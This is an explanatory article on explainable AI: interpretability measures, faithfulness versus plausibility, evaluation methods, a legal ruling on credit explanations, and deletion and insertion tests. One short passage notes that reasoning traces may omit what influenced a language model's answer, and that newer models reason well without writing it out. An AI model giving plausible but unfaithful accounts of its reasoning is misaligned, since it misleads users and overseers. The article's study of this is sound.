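# Measuring interpretability, and how explanations shape users' understanding and trust in AI

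## Explanations of AI decisions and the people who read them

In AI research, an explanation is anything given to a person to account for a model's output or behaviour, such as a chart of the inputs that most affected the output, an example, or a paragraph of text. A model is a program that has learned from data to turn inputs, such as the details on a loan form, into outputs, such as a credit score. Interpretability is the degree to which people can understand how a model produces its outputs. Researchers cannot observe it directly, so they infer it from things they can measure, such as how well people predict what the model will do next. Research on explanations and interpretability is often called explainable AI, or XAI.

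An explanation can describe a model accurately and still confuse its reader. It can also make readers feel well informed when they aren't, or inform them without improving their decisions. Much of the difficulty in judging explanations comes from treating accuracy, clarity, perceived understanding, actual understanding and better decisions as the same thing.

### Why a model's workings are hard to read

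Some models are short enough to read. If a bank scored its applicants with a two-term formula, anyone who can multiply could check the result. Most modern AI systems are neural networks, which pass an input through layers of small arithmetic units called neurons. The numbers that govern this arithmetic, called parameters, are set by training rather than chosen by a programmer. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) describes the internal state of such a system as millions of variables in a web of dependent behaviours, and the largest models now have trillions of parameters. While a language model works on a question, its intermediate results are lists of numbers called activations, which *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) calls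 opaque to a human reader. A developer can print out all of these numbers, but it is hard to know what they mean.

Researchers disagree about how hard it is to interpret individual neurons. Early studies found neurons that seemed to do several unrelated jobs, such as one in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In 2023 a project at OpenAI could make sense of only about 1.7 per cent of the neurons it examined, even by its most generous measure. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata, who started that project, now blames much of the confusion on weak tools and faults in older network designs. Preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B found one main job for roughly 90 per cent of the units counted, though the figure depends on the threshold for what counts as one job. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone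 and Dunlap (2026) also argue that single neurons are easier to interpret than earlier work assumed. But labelling each neuron does not by itself explain a decision that involves a great many of them, and a loan applicant could do little with a list of labels.

### Who asks for an explanation

Many automated systems work without explaining their decisions. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, give the example of sorting letters by postal code. They argue that people don't need an explanation when mistakes do little harm or when long use has shown that the system works. People need one when nobody can fully specify what the system should do. For example, a bank may want its lending to be fair but have no complete formula for fairness. A good accuracy figure then doesn't show whether the lending is fair, and an explanation gives a person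 the chance to notice if it isn't.

*Meaningful XAI Based on User-Centric Design Methodology* (2023) draws on legal requirements to identify four audiences for explanations: the teams that build a model, the people who operate or oversee it, the people its decisions affect, and the regulators, judges and auditors who examine it, usually after the fact.

Developers mostly want to find faults in the model. In *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues, 2019), one data scientist said that a model with 60 inputs might do just as well with five, and wanted help finding out. Professionals who use the output, such as loan officers and doctors, have to decide a case, often with little time. The same professional's needs also change. *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021) describes a doctor using a tool that predicts patients' risks, who wants an overview while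 learning the system and the reasons for one patient's score when treating that patient.

Wachter and colleagues propose that explanations should help people subject to a decision understand why it was made, give them grounds to contest it, and show them what would have to change for a better result. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people access to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. But the organisation that supplies this information may also want to protect trade secrets and prevent applicants from gaming the system. *The explanation dialogues* (2025), a study of what the regulation requires of explanations, uses a bank's credit model as a test case and has to assume that the bank's explanations are truthful.

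Stumpf, Teso and Daly report in *Explainability in Focus* that participants in a 2025 research seminar thought an auditor must actually understand the system, through explanations that accurately reflect its decision process and cover as many cases as possible. The participants considered it irrelevant to an audit how well people perform when they work with the system, although this matters a great deal to a loan officer's employer.

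Bhatt and colleagues interviewed roughly fifty people at about thirty organisations and found that machine-learning engineers were the most common readers of explanations, followed by experts such as loan officers and content moderators. Explanations seldom reached the people affected by the decisions. Organisations held them back because they often clashed with experts' judgement, and because some were slow to compute or risked exposing private data. The interviews predate the chatbots that now show written reasoning to the public.

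### One loan decision, explained four ways

Suppose that a bank sorts income and savings into numbered bands and scores each applicant as follows:

score = 2 × income band + 1 × savings band

A higher score is better for the applicant. One applicant is in income band 3 and savings band 5, and so scores 11. The average applicant, with bands 2 and 1, scores 5. The bank could account for the 11 in any of these ways:

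| Form of explanation | What the applicant reads |
|---|---|
| Visible formula | 2 × 3 + 1 × 5 = 11 |
| Feature attribution | Average score 5; income +2; savings +4; your score 11 |
| Counterfactual | With savings of 2 the score would have been 8. |
| Written paragraph | Your savings are far above those of a typical applicant and did most to raise your score. Your income is slightly above typical and helped too. |

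The formula is the whole model. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) describes a simple model as its own best explanation, because it represents itself perfectly and people can understand it. The other three forms are post-hoc explanations, which a separate method produces after the model has computed the score. A large neural network's formula would have millions of terms, so readers often get only post-hoc explanations.

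A feature attribution gives each input (a "feature") a number for its contribution to the output. For a model that only multiplies and adds, as this one does, Lundberg and Lee compute the contribution as the input's weight times its difference from its average, provided the inputs vary independently. Income contributes 2 × (3 − 2) = 2 and savings 1 × (5 − 1) = 4. Adding these to the average score of 5 gives the model's output, 11.

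The formula and the attribution can give readers opposite impressions of which input matters more. Income has twice the weight of savings in the formula, so someone reading the formula would probably pick income, while someone reading the attribution would pick savings. Both have the arithmetic right. An extra band of income moves the score further than an extra band of savings, but this applicant differs from the average mainly in savings.

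Attribution gets harder when inputs interact. If the bank added a bonus of 3 points for applicants who are above average on both counts, this score would rise to 14. If we start from the average applicant and raise income first, income adds 2 and savings then adds 7, because raising savings triggers the bonus. In the reverse order, savings adds 4 and income adds 5. Lundberg and Lee's SHAP method averages each input's contribution over all such orders, so income gets 3.5 and savings 5.5. They prove that, among methods that explain an output as a sum of contributions, only this averaging meets three conditions: the contributions add up to the model's output, an absent input receives zero, and if the model changes so that an input contributes more, the number assigned to that input does not fall.

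A counterfactual explanation describes how the output would have differed if some input had been different. In Wachter and colleagues' example, a bank tells a rejected applicant that an income of £45,000 instead of £30,000 would have secured the loan. The bank can produce such a statement by running the model again on altered inputs, without revealing how the model works. Many counterfactuals are true of the same decision, and which one helps depends partly on what the applicant can change. For example, "With income of 2 the score would have been 9" is as correct as the sentence about savings. A reader of the savings sentence can work out that three bands of savings were worth three points, but learns nothing about income.

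The written paragraph is the easiest to read, but it has none of the numbers. A clerk, a template or a language model could have produced it, and a reader could not tell which from the wording.

### Heatmaps, reasoning traces and internal features

For images, the usual explanation is a heatmap, also called a saliency map, which colours the regions that most influenced the output. It is a feature attribution in which the features are pixels rather than income and savings. If the colour falls on a ruler beside a skin lesion instead of on the lesion, a doctor has reason to suspect that the model learned to rely on the ruler.

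A reasoning trace is the text a language model writes before it gives its answer. The trace can influence the answer, but it may not include everything else that influenced it. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Some products add another layer between the user and the model by showing only a summary of the trace.

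Other explanations describe a network's internal features. Here, a "feature" is a pattern of activity inside the network that corresponds to some concept, rather than an input such as income. Researchers may label a feature based on the texts that activate it. The natural language autoencoders of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues instead turn a list of activations directly into a description in words, and a second model tries to rebuild the activations from that description.

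### Faithfulness and plausibility

The bank's applicant could instead have received this paragraph: "Your steady employment and your long record of repaying debts make you a reliable borrower." This explanation is false because the model has no input for employment or past debts, though it reads well and resembles what a human lender might write. An applicant who believed it might spend a year building up a repayment record without improving their score.

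*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) provides the standard terms for what went wrong. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what the model did, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation seems to a reader. The paragraph about employment is plausible but unfaithful. An explanation can also be faithful but implausible. The attribution of +2 for income and +4 for savings is correct, but a loan officer who knows only that income counts double may well take it for a mistake.

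Some methods favour plausibility because of how they are built. Jacovi and Goldberg point to systems in which a separate text generator learns from explanations that people wrote. The generator learns to write what a person would say, with no guarantee that the model worked that way. They also consider a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's real reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case here, because nothing prompts the judge to doubt it.

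Asking readers whether an explanation looks right measures its plausibility, not its faithfulness. People who could tell by inspection that an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and would not need it. Better decisions do not establish faithfulness either. To show this, Jacovi and Goldberg describe a hypothetical system that highlights random meaningful words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to accept the answers with sensible-looking highlights, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlights had nothing to do with how the model reached its answers. Researchers have had to test for faithfulness indirectly, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still calls faithfulness an open problem because the results of these tests can vary across tasks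 and models.

### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim sort the ways of evaluating explanations by how close they come to actual use. The most direct, which they call application-grounded evaluation, tests explanations with real users doing their real task. *Evaluation of Interpretability Methods*, a textbook chapter, gives the example of radiologists trying software that marks fractures on X-rays. For the loan model, a bank could have its officers decide applications with and without the explanations and compare the errors they catch. As a demanding baseline, Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest measuring how much explanations written by other people help with the same task. These experiments give strong evidence about the task tested, but they are slow, and experts' time is expensive.

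Human-grounded evaluation tests explanations with people but simplifies the task so that members of the public can take part. Participants might choose the better of two explanations, predict the model's output from an explanation and an input, or say what would have to change to produce a different output. Choosing between two explanations mostly measures how plausible they seem. A harder test is simulatability, the ability to predict a model's output on a new case. For example, a reader who has the loan model's formula can work out that its output for an applicant with income 3 and savings 3 is 9. A reader who has seen only "+2" and "+4" cannot work this out without also knowing the average bands and that every band of savings counts the same. A reader who has only the written paragraph can conclude no more than that the output is less than 11.

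In functionally-grounded evaluation, a program scores explanations without involving people. It computes a proxy metric, a score that stands in for the explanation's value to people, such as the number of inputs an explanation mentions or the depth of a decision tree (a model structured as a branching series of questions). These scores take little computation and are repeatable, which makes them attractive for comparing dozens of methods. However, an explanation can score well by omitting important information. For example, the counterfactual about savings scores better than the formula on number of inputs because it mentions one instead of two, but it leaves out income, the input with the larger weight.

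For this reason, Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend the approach mainly where experiments with people have already validated the type of model or the score. They also allow it where a method is still immature or where experiments on people would be unethical. They list as an open problem which proxies predict success in which real applications. They also doubt that all applications have the same needs, which is a reason to be wary of any single score.

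## Why there is no single score for interpretability

A bank can report the accuracy of its loan model as one number, such as the share of past applicants whose repayment the model predicted correctly. Interpretability can't be counted this way. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, describe it as a latent property, which researchers can only infer from the factors that influence it and the outcomes it affects. Designers can change factors such as the number of inputs, the layout of the screen, or whether users see the formula. Researchers can then measure outcomes such as how closely people predict the model's output, whether they follow its advice and whether they find its faults.

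Showing people how a model works can improve one of these outcomes and worsen another. In experiments on apartment prices, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that people who saw the formula of a two-input model predicted its output better, but seeing a formula often made people worse at correcting the model's large mistakes. Researchers who measured only one of these outcomes would reach opposite conclusions about whether showing the formula made the model more interpretable, depending on which one they chose.

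### Several ideas under one word

Interpretability has no single score partly because people use the word for different things. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, separates four. In the strictest sense, a model is interpretable if a person can work through every calculation from input to output in a reasonable time. A looser sense, decomposability, requires each input, parameter and calculation to have a meaning a person can grasp. Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure. For some kinds of model, mathematicians can prove that training will settle on a single solution. Finally, a post-hoc explanation may tell people something useful about an output without revealing how the model works.

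A model can satisfy one of these ideas and fail another. If a model like the bank's, which only multiplies and adds, had ten thousand inputs, its training procedure would still be well understood, but nobody could do its arithmetic by hand. Lipton argues that such a model, or a very deep decision tree, may be less transparent than a compact neural network. Similarly, a human expert such as a loan officer can give reasons for a decision, which are post-hoc explanations, but nobody can inspect the calculations in the officer's brain.

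Even a part of a model that is easy to read can mislead. In a model of flu risk, for example, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also has inputs for old age, infancy and weak immunity. Someone who takes the weight to be the vaccine's effect could draw the wrong conclusion even though the number is accurate.

People also want interpretability for different reasons. Lipton lists trust, the search for causes, confidence that a model will work in new conditions, information that helps people make decisions, and fairness. One of his examples is a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia and rated patients with asthma as lower risk. These patients did die less often, because they had received more aggressive treatment. But a hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat first would have given patients with asthma less of the treatment that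 had lowered their risk. To find such a fault, a doctor needs to see how asthma affects the prediction, and an explanation can fail to show this even if it is short, stable and pleasant to read.

In measurement theory, this is a problem of construct validity, the degree to which a measurement captures the thing it is named after. Suppose that a researcher counts the inputs an explanation mentions and calls the result an interpretability score. Even if the count is accurate, the researcher would need evidence that it agrees with other signs of interpretability, such as people's success in predicting the model (convergent validity), and that it doesn't simply track something else, such as how attractive the explanation looks (discriminant validity). The apartment results show that convergent validity can be lacking, since two reasonable signs of interpretability disagreed.

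### The argument against a universal score

Better measurement might still produce a valid single score one day. The argument that it can't, at least not for all readers at once, has three premises:

1. An explanation answers a question that someone asks for some purpose.
2. The qualities that people want in explanations conflict, so improving one often costs another.
3. No weighting of those qualities is right for every reader and every purpose.

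Any formula that combines several qualities into one number must give each quality a weight. If the premises are true, the right weights depend on who is reading the explanation and why, so no score that ignores the reader and the purpose can measure how good an explanation is. The argument does not rule out scores that apply to one kind of reader doing one kind of task.

### Every explanation answers someone's question

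The philosopher Bas van Fraassen treated explanations as answers to why-questions, and held that the meaning of such a question depends on the alternatives the asker has in mind. *Explainable AI* (2017), a paper on what AI researchers can learn from the social sciences, phrases these questions as "Why P rather than Q?", where Q is the outcome the asker expected.

The bank's applicant, with income band 3 and savings band 5, scored 11. If she asks why she scored 11 rather than the average of 5, the answer is mostly her savings. Suppose her neighbour, with income band 5 and savings band 5, scored 15. If the applicant asks why she scored 11 rather than 15, the answer is entirely her income, because they are in the same savings band. Both answers are true of the same model and score. They are also easier to give than a full account because, as *Explainable AI* points out, the explainer needs to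 know only what differs between the two cases.

Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a survey of research on how people explain things to each other, adds that people rarely expect to hear the complete cause of an event. They expect part of it, which the explainer chooses based on what the listener already seems to believe. For example, an officer who knows the bank's formula needs only an applicant's bands, while the applicant may need to hear that income counts double.

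People build explanations for different purposes. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper calling for firmer foundations in the field, asked 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project. Twenty had wanted to understand patterns in data, 20 to increase trust, 18 to find faults in a model, and only three to comply with regulations. Respondents could choose more than one purpose, so some expected a single explanation to serve several.

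The truth of an explanation does not depend on who reads it. "With savings of 2 the score would have been 8" is correct for the applicant, the officer and the auditor alike. Sokol and Vogt (2024), in *What Does Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Actually Tell Us?*, therefore propose checking by computation whether an explanation's content is correct, and testing its presentation separately on the people who will read it. This seems right, so researchers can score one part of an explanation's quality, its correctness, without regard to the reader.

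But an explanation can be correct and still useless for the task, as Sokol and Vogt also note. Moshkovitz and colleagues give the example of a counterfactual that describes the model perfectly but would require people to change their age. Another example is a heatmap that correctly marks a breast lesion the radiologist had already found, but gives no information about risk factors or what to do next. Both explanations would score highly on correctness.

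### The qualities people want, and how they conflict

In *Unifying VXAI*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) reviewed measures that programs can compute without human participants. They found more than 400 such measures in 362 publications and sorted them into 41 groups. Eighteen groups directly measure faithfulness, 12 measure plausibility, and only one measures how quickly a method produces explanations. Few of the measures come with a threshold for what counts as a good score.

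The review also compares earlier lists of desirable qualities. One of the longest, by Nauta and colleagues, has twelve:

| Concerns | Property | What it asks of an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Correctness | It is true of the model. |
| Content | Completeness | It covers the model's reasoning fully. |
| Content | Consistency | The same input gets the same explanation every time. |
| Content | Continuity | Similar inputs get similar explanations. |
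| Content | Contrastivity | It is specific to the output it explains. |
| Content | Covariate complexity | It uses concepts that people can follow. |
| Presentation | Compactness | It is short. |
| Presentation | Composition | Its format makes it clear. |
| Presentation | Confidence | It shows how certain the model or the explanation is. |
| Reader | Context | It is relevant to the reader's needs. |
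| Reader | Coherence | It fits what the reader knows and expects. |
| Reader | Controllability | The reader can interact with it. |

Dembinsky and colleagues use a shorter list of seven qualities. They leave out context, which depends on the needs of particular users, and controllability, partly because the only available way to measure it involves users. These choices are sensible for a review of automatic measures, but they mean that the qualities most closely tied to the user are the most likely to be missing from an automatic score.

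Researchers even disagree about what some of the qualities mean. Nauta and colleagues define consistency to include similar explanations for different models trained on the same data. Dembinsky and colleagues reject this because two models can reach the same outputs by different reasoning, and faithful explanations should then differ.

Several of the qualities in the table conflict with each other. The clearest conflict is between completeness and compactness, since a short account of a model with millions of parameters has to leave most of it out. Correctness can also conflict with coherence, as when a heatmap correctly shows that a model relied on the ruler beside a skin lesion. Dembinsky and colleagues warn that a common test, which compares explanations with the regions or words people marked as important, gives a truthful explanation a low score when the model reasons in an unexpected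 way.

Correctness can also conflict with continuity. In the version of the loan model with a bonus for applicants who are above average on both inputs, SHAP gave savings a contribution of 5.5 for the applicant with income 3. Another applicant has the same savings but misses the bonus because their income is 2, which is only average, and SHAP gives their savings a contribution of 4. The applicants are only one income band apart, but the contributions differ because the bonus makes the model's output jump between those bands. A method that reported 4.75 for both applicants would be more continuous but incorrect for each of them.

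SHAP can also take too long to compute. The two inputs in this example can change in only two orders, but ten inputs can change in more than 3.6 million, so checking every order soon becomes impractical as inputs are added. Faster approximations may be less exact.

These conflicts do not arise in very small models. The formula of the two-input loan model, for example, is complete, correct and short, and it gives the same result every time. The second premise is therefore false for models that small, but it holds for models too large to read, which are also the ones people most need explained.

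Faithfulness alone is hard to reduce to a single number. Moshkovitz and colleagues note that researchers test heatmaps by scrambling the model's parameters, altering its inputs or retraining it, and that a heatmap method may pass some of these tests but fail others.

### How the weights decide the winner

Suppose someone combines fidelity and brevity into one score for explanations of a bank's larger model, which uses 20 inputs. Explanation A describes the model with two of those inputs, and Explanation B with 14. Fidelity, a common measure of faithfulness, is the share of applicants for whom the explanation gives the same decision as the model. Brevity is the share of inputs the explanation leaves out.

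| | Fidelity | Brevity |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation A | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Explanation B | 0.97 | 0.30 |

Let *w* be the weight on fidelity, between 0 and 1, so that brevity gets the rest:

score = *w* × fidelity + (1 − *w*) × brevity

For A this comes to 0.90 − 0.10*w*, and for B to 0.30 + 0.67*w*. The two are equal when 0.77*w* = 0.60, or *w* ≈ 0.78. A scores higher below that weight, and B above it. An applicant who wants the main reasons might weight the two qualities equally, and would prefer A by 0.85 to 0.64. An auditor who puts 0.9 on fidelity would prefer B by 0.90 to 0.81. Neither is mistaken, and no further fact about the model or the explanations would show otherwise.

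Agreeing on the weight isn't enough, because the ranking also depends on the scale chosen for each quality. Suppose brevity is instead 1 divided by the number of inputs mentioned, which is just as reasonable. A's brevity becomes 0.50 and B's 0.07, and the crossover moves to a weight of about 0.72 on fidelity. At a weight of 0.75, the new definition therefore changes the winner from A to B.

Some researchers combine scores with a harmonic mean, an average that drops sharply if any one score is low. With the original numbers, A leads by 0.85 to 0.46. The formula has no visible weights, but it treats the two qualities as equally important, and the applicant and the auditor disagree about how much each one matters. Dembinsky and colleagues found proposals for weighted sums and harmonic means, but no consensus on how to combine scores. An auditor might also refuse to trade one quality for the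 other, and reject any explanation with fidelity below 0.95, however brief.

Some explanations can be compared without weighting their qualities. An Explanation C with fidelity 0.75 and brevity 0.25 would score lower than both A and B on both qualities, so anyone who cares only about these two qualities should reject it. Researchers can therefore discard many bad explanations without agreeing on which quality matters most, and disagree only about how to rank the rest.

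### The comparison with intelligence and pain

Psychologists summarise intelligence in one number, and doctors ask patients to rate their pain from 0 to 10, although they can't observe either directly. If these scores are legitimate, the fact that nobody can observe interpretability directly doesn't rule out a score for it.

That is correct, but the three premises don't rely on interpretability being hidden. A single score would need evidence like that behind intelligence tests. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, so an intelligence test can weight its parts in various reasonable ways and still rank people similarly. If explanations that helped people predict a model also helped them catch its mistakes and contest its decisions, the choice of weights would hardly matter for interpretability either. The third premise is therefore partly empirical, and experiments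 could weaken it. The apartment experiments lend it some support, though they covered only simple models and one kind of task.

Pain is a weaker comparison. A pain rating describes one patient's experience at one time, and a doctor would not expect everyone with a broken wrist to give the same number. The argument allows for scores like this that depend on the person. Patients are also the best authority on how much pain they feel. Readers can say how well informed they feel, but they may be wrong about how well they understand the model.

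### Scores for a fixed reader and task

If the bank specifies both the reader and the task, it can again use an objective score. It could count how many wrong decisions its loan officers catch in an hour with each kind of explanation. The bank doesn't have to weigh fidelity against brevity in the abstract, because the count reflects whatever helps the officers catch mistakes.

Moshkovitz and colleagues propose a cheaper approach called task-grounded objective evaluation. A program computes scores for qualities such as stability or brevity, but researchers treat the usefulness of each quality as a hypothesis about one task. For example, the bank could give officers explanations that differ in brevity and stability, and see which scores predict the number of mistakes caught. If only brevity did, the bank could use it to screen new explanations for that task. It would still need to test the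 best candidates on officers, since Moshkovitz and colleagues present the scores as a complement to experiments with people.

Current practice falls far short of this. The same paper used a language model to classify the claims in 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. Of these papers, 56 per cent reported testing faithfulness, but only 11 per cent included a study with users. The classifications are approximate; they matched human answers in 88 per cent of checks, but only 25 were made. In the survey of 34 practitioners and researchers, 15 said they did not know how to check the quality of an explanation.

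Task-grounded evaluation measures explanations without relying on a universal score. Moshkovitz and colleagues reject a universal benchmark and ask researchers to state the task, the audience, the criteria for success and the relevant trade-offs. For example, a bank that knew which explanations helped its officers catch mistakes would still know little about which ones helped applicants contest a refusal.

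Relying on any proxy for long is also risky. Some methods for producing counterfactuals search for the smallest change to the input that alters the output. We learn little from scoring them on the size of that change, because they are designed to minimise it. Dembinsky and colleagues connect this with Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to become less reliable once people optimise for it. A proxy that predicted officers' performance last year could stop doing so once designers started building explanations to score well on it.

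Using a different measure for every task has drawbacks. Seth and Sankarapu (2025), in *Bridging the Gap in XAI*, argue that the lack of standard measures lets researchers adjust a test's settings until their own method looks good, and leaves regulators with results they can't compare. But Seth and Sankarapu also want measures that suit each use, with separate benchmarks for fields such as healthcare and finance. A regulator could set the test procedure in advance and require banks to report several scores side by side, which would limit manipulation without imposing one set of weights on everyone.

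### Measuring fairness or safety instead

Krishnan's *Against Interpretability* (2020) goes further and questions whether interpretability deserves so much attention. The paper argues that the word has no precise meaning when applied to algorithms, and that people often want interpretability only as a means to something else, such as justifying a decision or avoiding discrimination. By treating opacity as the problem, they overlook other solutions. A bank that wants to know whether it refuses women more often than equally creditworthy men can compare their refusal rates without explaining the model, and this comparison is probably better evidence than a chart of influential inputs.

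Krishnan's advice seems sound when someone can state the goal and test it directly. It is harder to follow when they can't, which is when Doshi-Velez and Kim think people need explanations. In the pneumonia example, a hospital could have tested directly for harm to patients with asthma, but only if someone had thought of asthma. Seeing how the model treated asthma could have given them the idea. A direct test would then be the better way to check whether a revised model had fixed the problem.

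Sometimes understanding is also part of the goal. People who want to challenge a bank's decision about them need to know the reasons for it, and a favourable statistic about the bank's fairness wouldn't give them those reasons.

### A legal standard that depends on the recipient

European law now applies a standard of this kind. In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit company Dun & Bradstreet had rated her a poor risk. Dun & Bradstreet told her little more than that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight, and said that trade secrecy protected the rest. An Austrian court found that the company had not told her enough to understand how it had arrived at her score, and a court in Vienna later asked the EU's highest court what a sufficient explanation would contain.

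In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the General Data Protection Regulation gives people subject to automated decisions a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data. The explanation must also be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The court derived this standard from the purpose of the explanation, which is to let people express their view of the decision and contest it.

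The ruling therefore requires an explanation to be both faithful and understandable to a particular reader, and a high score on one does not make up for failure on the other. The Vienna court saw clear signs that the information the customer had received was false, because it showed her credit standing as very good while the actual assessment had treated her as unable to pay €10 a month. Making this information clearer would not have helped her. A printout of the whole algorithm would have been perfectly faithful, but it would not have met the standard either. The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), suggests that a company might instead tell people how far a change in their data would have led to a different result, which is a counterfactual explanation.

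The formula that fails as an explanation to the customer may still be what an official needs to check whether the company has told the truth. An expert appointed by the Vienna court had listed the formula among the things needed to verify the company's account, along with the customer's data, the value assigned to each factor, the ranges within which different data received the same value, and a list of scores from the six months before and after hers. The Court of Justice held that a company claiming trade secrecy must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much of it the customer may see.

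## Measuring whether an explanation matches the model

An official who has the bank's formula can check an explanation of an applicant's score with a calculator. This doesn't work for a large neural network, so researchers often test faithfulness by running the network on altered inputs and seeing how the output changes. The results don't depend on who reads the explanation, so faithfulness seems to be the part of an explanation's quality that researchers can measure objectively.

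Researchers have found it difficult to measure whether an explanation matches the model, even for feature attributions, the type they have tested most. Explanations of internal features and reasoning traces need separate tests.

### Deletion and insertion tests

If a heatmap correctly marks the pixels that led a model to label a photograph "dog", covering those pixels first should make the model's score for "dog" fall quickly. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko turned this idea into a pair of tests in 2018, and Dembinsky and colleagues have since counted 75 publications that propose tests of roughly this kind.

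The deletion test has four steps:

1. Rank the inputs from most to least important, according to the explanation.
2. Replace the top input with a neutral value, called the baseline, and run the model again.
3. Replace the next input as well, and continue until every input has its baseline value.
4. Average the outputs from all these runs.

As a formula, with *d* inputs:

deletion score = [*f*(*x*₁) + *f*(*x*₂) + … + *f*(*x*_d)] / *d*

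Here *f* is the model and *x*ₖ is the original case with its *k* highest-ranked inputs set to their baseline values. A low score is good because it means the output fell early. The insertion test starts with every input at its baseline value and restores the inputs in the same order. In this test a high score is good, because restoring the most important inputs should raise the output quickly.

### How the baseline changes the result

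For a photograph, the baseline might be a black or grey image, random noise, or a blurred copy of the photograph. None is obviously right, and the choice can determine which explanation scores best.

The loan model shows this with two inputs. Our applicant scored 11, and compared with the average applicant, her income contributed 2 and her savings 4. Compared with an imaginary applicant who has zero for both, income contributes 6 and savings 5. We can try to settle which input matters more by running the deletion test on both rankings:

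| Baseline | Income removed first | Savings removed first | Better ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11 → 5 → 0, score 2.5 | 11 → 6 → 0, score 3 | Income first |
| Average applicant | 11 → 9 → 5, score 7 | 11 → 7 → 5, score 6 | Savings first |

Each attribution scores best when the test uses the baseline that produced it. The test therefore checks the arithmetic, but it can't determine which comparison the applicant should care about. Someone has to choose the baseline, which is the "Q" in "Why P rather than Q?"

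In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) proved a similar result for all models that only multiply and add. With a baseline of zero, four well-known methods tie for the best deletion score. If the test adds random noise to the inputs instead, two other methods score best, including Saliency, which ranks inputs by how steeply the output changes with each.

The same problem appears in large networks. Picard and colleagues tested more than 15 attribution methods on over 2,000 photographs, using ResNet50, a common image classifier. The methods' rankings on the deletion test changed substantially with the baseline, so someone could favor a particular method by choosing a baseline that suited it.

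Changing the baseline doesn't always change how methods rank. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (Møller, Ibragimov and Igel, 2026) compared three methods under three baselines, scoring each method by its insertion score minus its deletion score. The scores varied a lot between baselines, but the order of the methods stayed the same. This is weak evidence that the order would hold more generally, because the comparison covered only three methods and one network.

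### When either of two inputs is enough

Suppose another bank's model approves anyone whose income or savings is above average, with an output of 1 for approval and 0 for refusal. Our applicant is above average on both, so the output is 1. If we replace either her income or her savings with the average, the output is still 1, because the other is enough for approval. A method that replaces one input at a time would therefore give each a contribution of 1 − 1 = 0, as if neither mattered, although replacing both would change the approval to a refusal.

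SHAP handles this case better. If we start from the average applicant and restore the two inputs one at a time, the first adds 1 and the second adds nothing, so averaging over both orders gives each input 0.5. But a reader can't tell from these values that either input alone would have been enough, because a model that added half a point for each condition would get the same attribution.

The deletion test also has trouble here. Suppose that the application form includes a phone number, which the model ignores:

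| Ranking in the explanation | Deletion score (lower is better) | Insertion score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Income, savings, phone | (1 + 0 + 0) / 3 = 0.33 | (1 + 1 + 1) / 3 = 1 |
| Income, phone, savings | (1 + 1 + 0) / 3 = 0.67 | (1 + 1 + 1) / 3 = 1 |
| Phone, income, savings | (1 + 1 + 0) / 3 = 0.67 | (0 + 1 + 1) / 3 = 0.67 |

The deletion test gives the same score to an explanation that puts the phone number first as to one that puts income first, because in both cases the model keeps approving until income and savings have both been removed. The insertion test gives those two explanations different scores, but it gives the top two rows the same score. Deletion measures whether the top inputs are necessary for the output, and insertion measures whether they are sufficient. When one input can substitute for another, a researcher who reports only one of the tests may miss a serious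 mistake in the explanation.

In practice, an input often contains several features that could each lead a model to the same output. For example, an image model may be able to recognise a dog from its ears, nose or coat, so covering the ears may barely change the output even if the model used them.

### Inputs unlike any the model has seen

A photograph with half its pixels blacked out may be out-of-distribution, meaning unlike anything in the model's training data. If the model's score for "dog" falls, researchers can't be sure whether it fell because they removed the evidence for a dog or just because the image is unfamiliar to the model.

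Picard and colleagues measured how unfamiliar the altered photographs were to the network at each step. On average, about 80 per cent of the insertion score came from out-of-distribution images, whereas most of the deletion score came from more ordinary images. This may explain why the insertion test ranked methods more consistently across baselines. A method could do well on it by quickly making a strange image look familiar again, whatever the baseline, so the consistency is a weak reason to prefer insertion.

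None of the usual baselines solved the problem, because those that removed more information also made the images less familiar. Filling the gaps with realistic detail from an image generator can put back the information the test was meant to remove. For example, if a model identifies huskies by the snow behind them and the test removes the snow, the generator may add more snow. The score for "husky" then stays high, and a correct heatmap looks wrong. Picard and colleagues propose computing a separate baseline for each network, an image that gives the network's last layer almost no information to use. This gave a better compromise between removing information and keeping images familiar, but it did not eliminate the trade-off.

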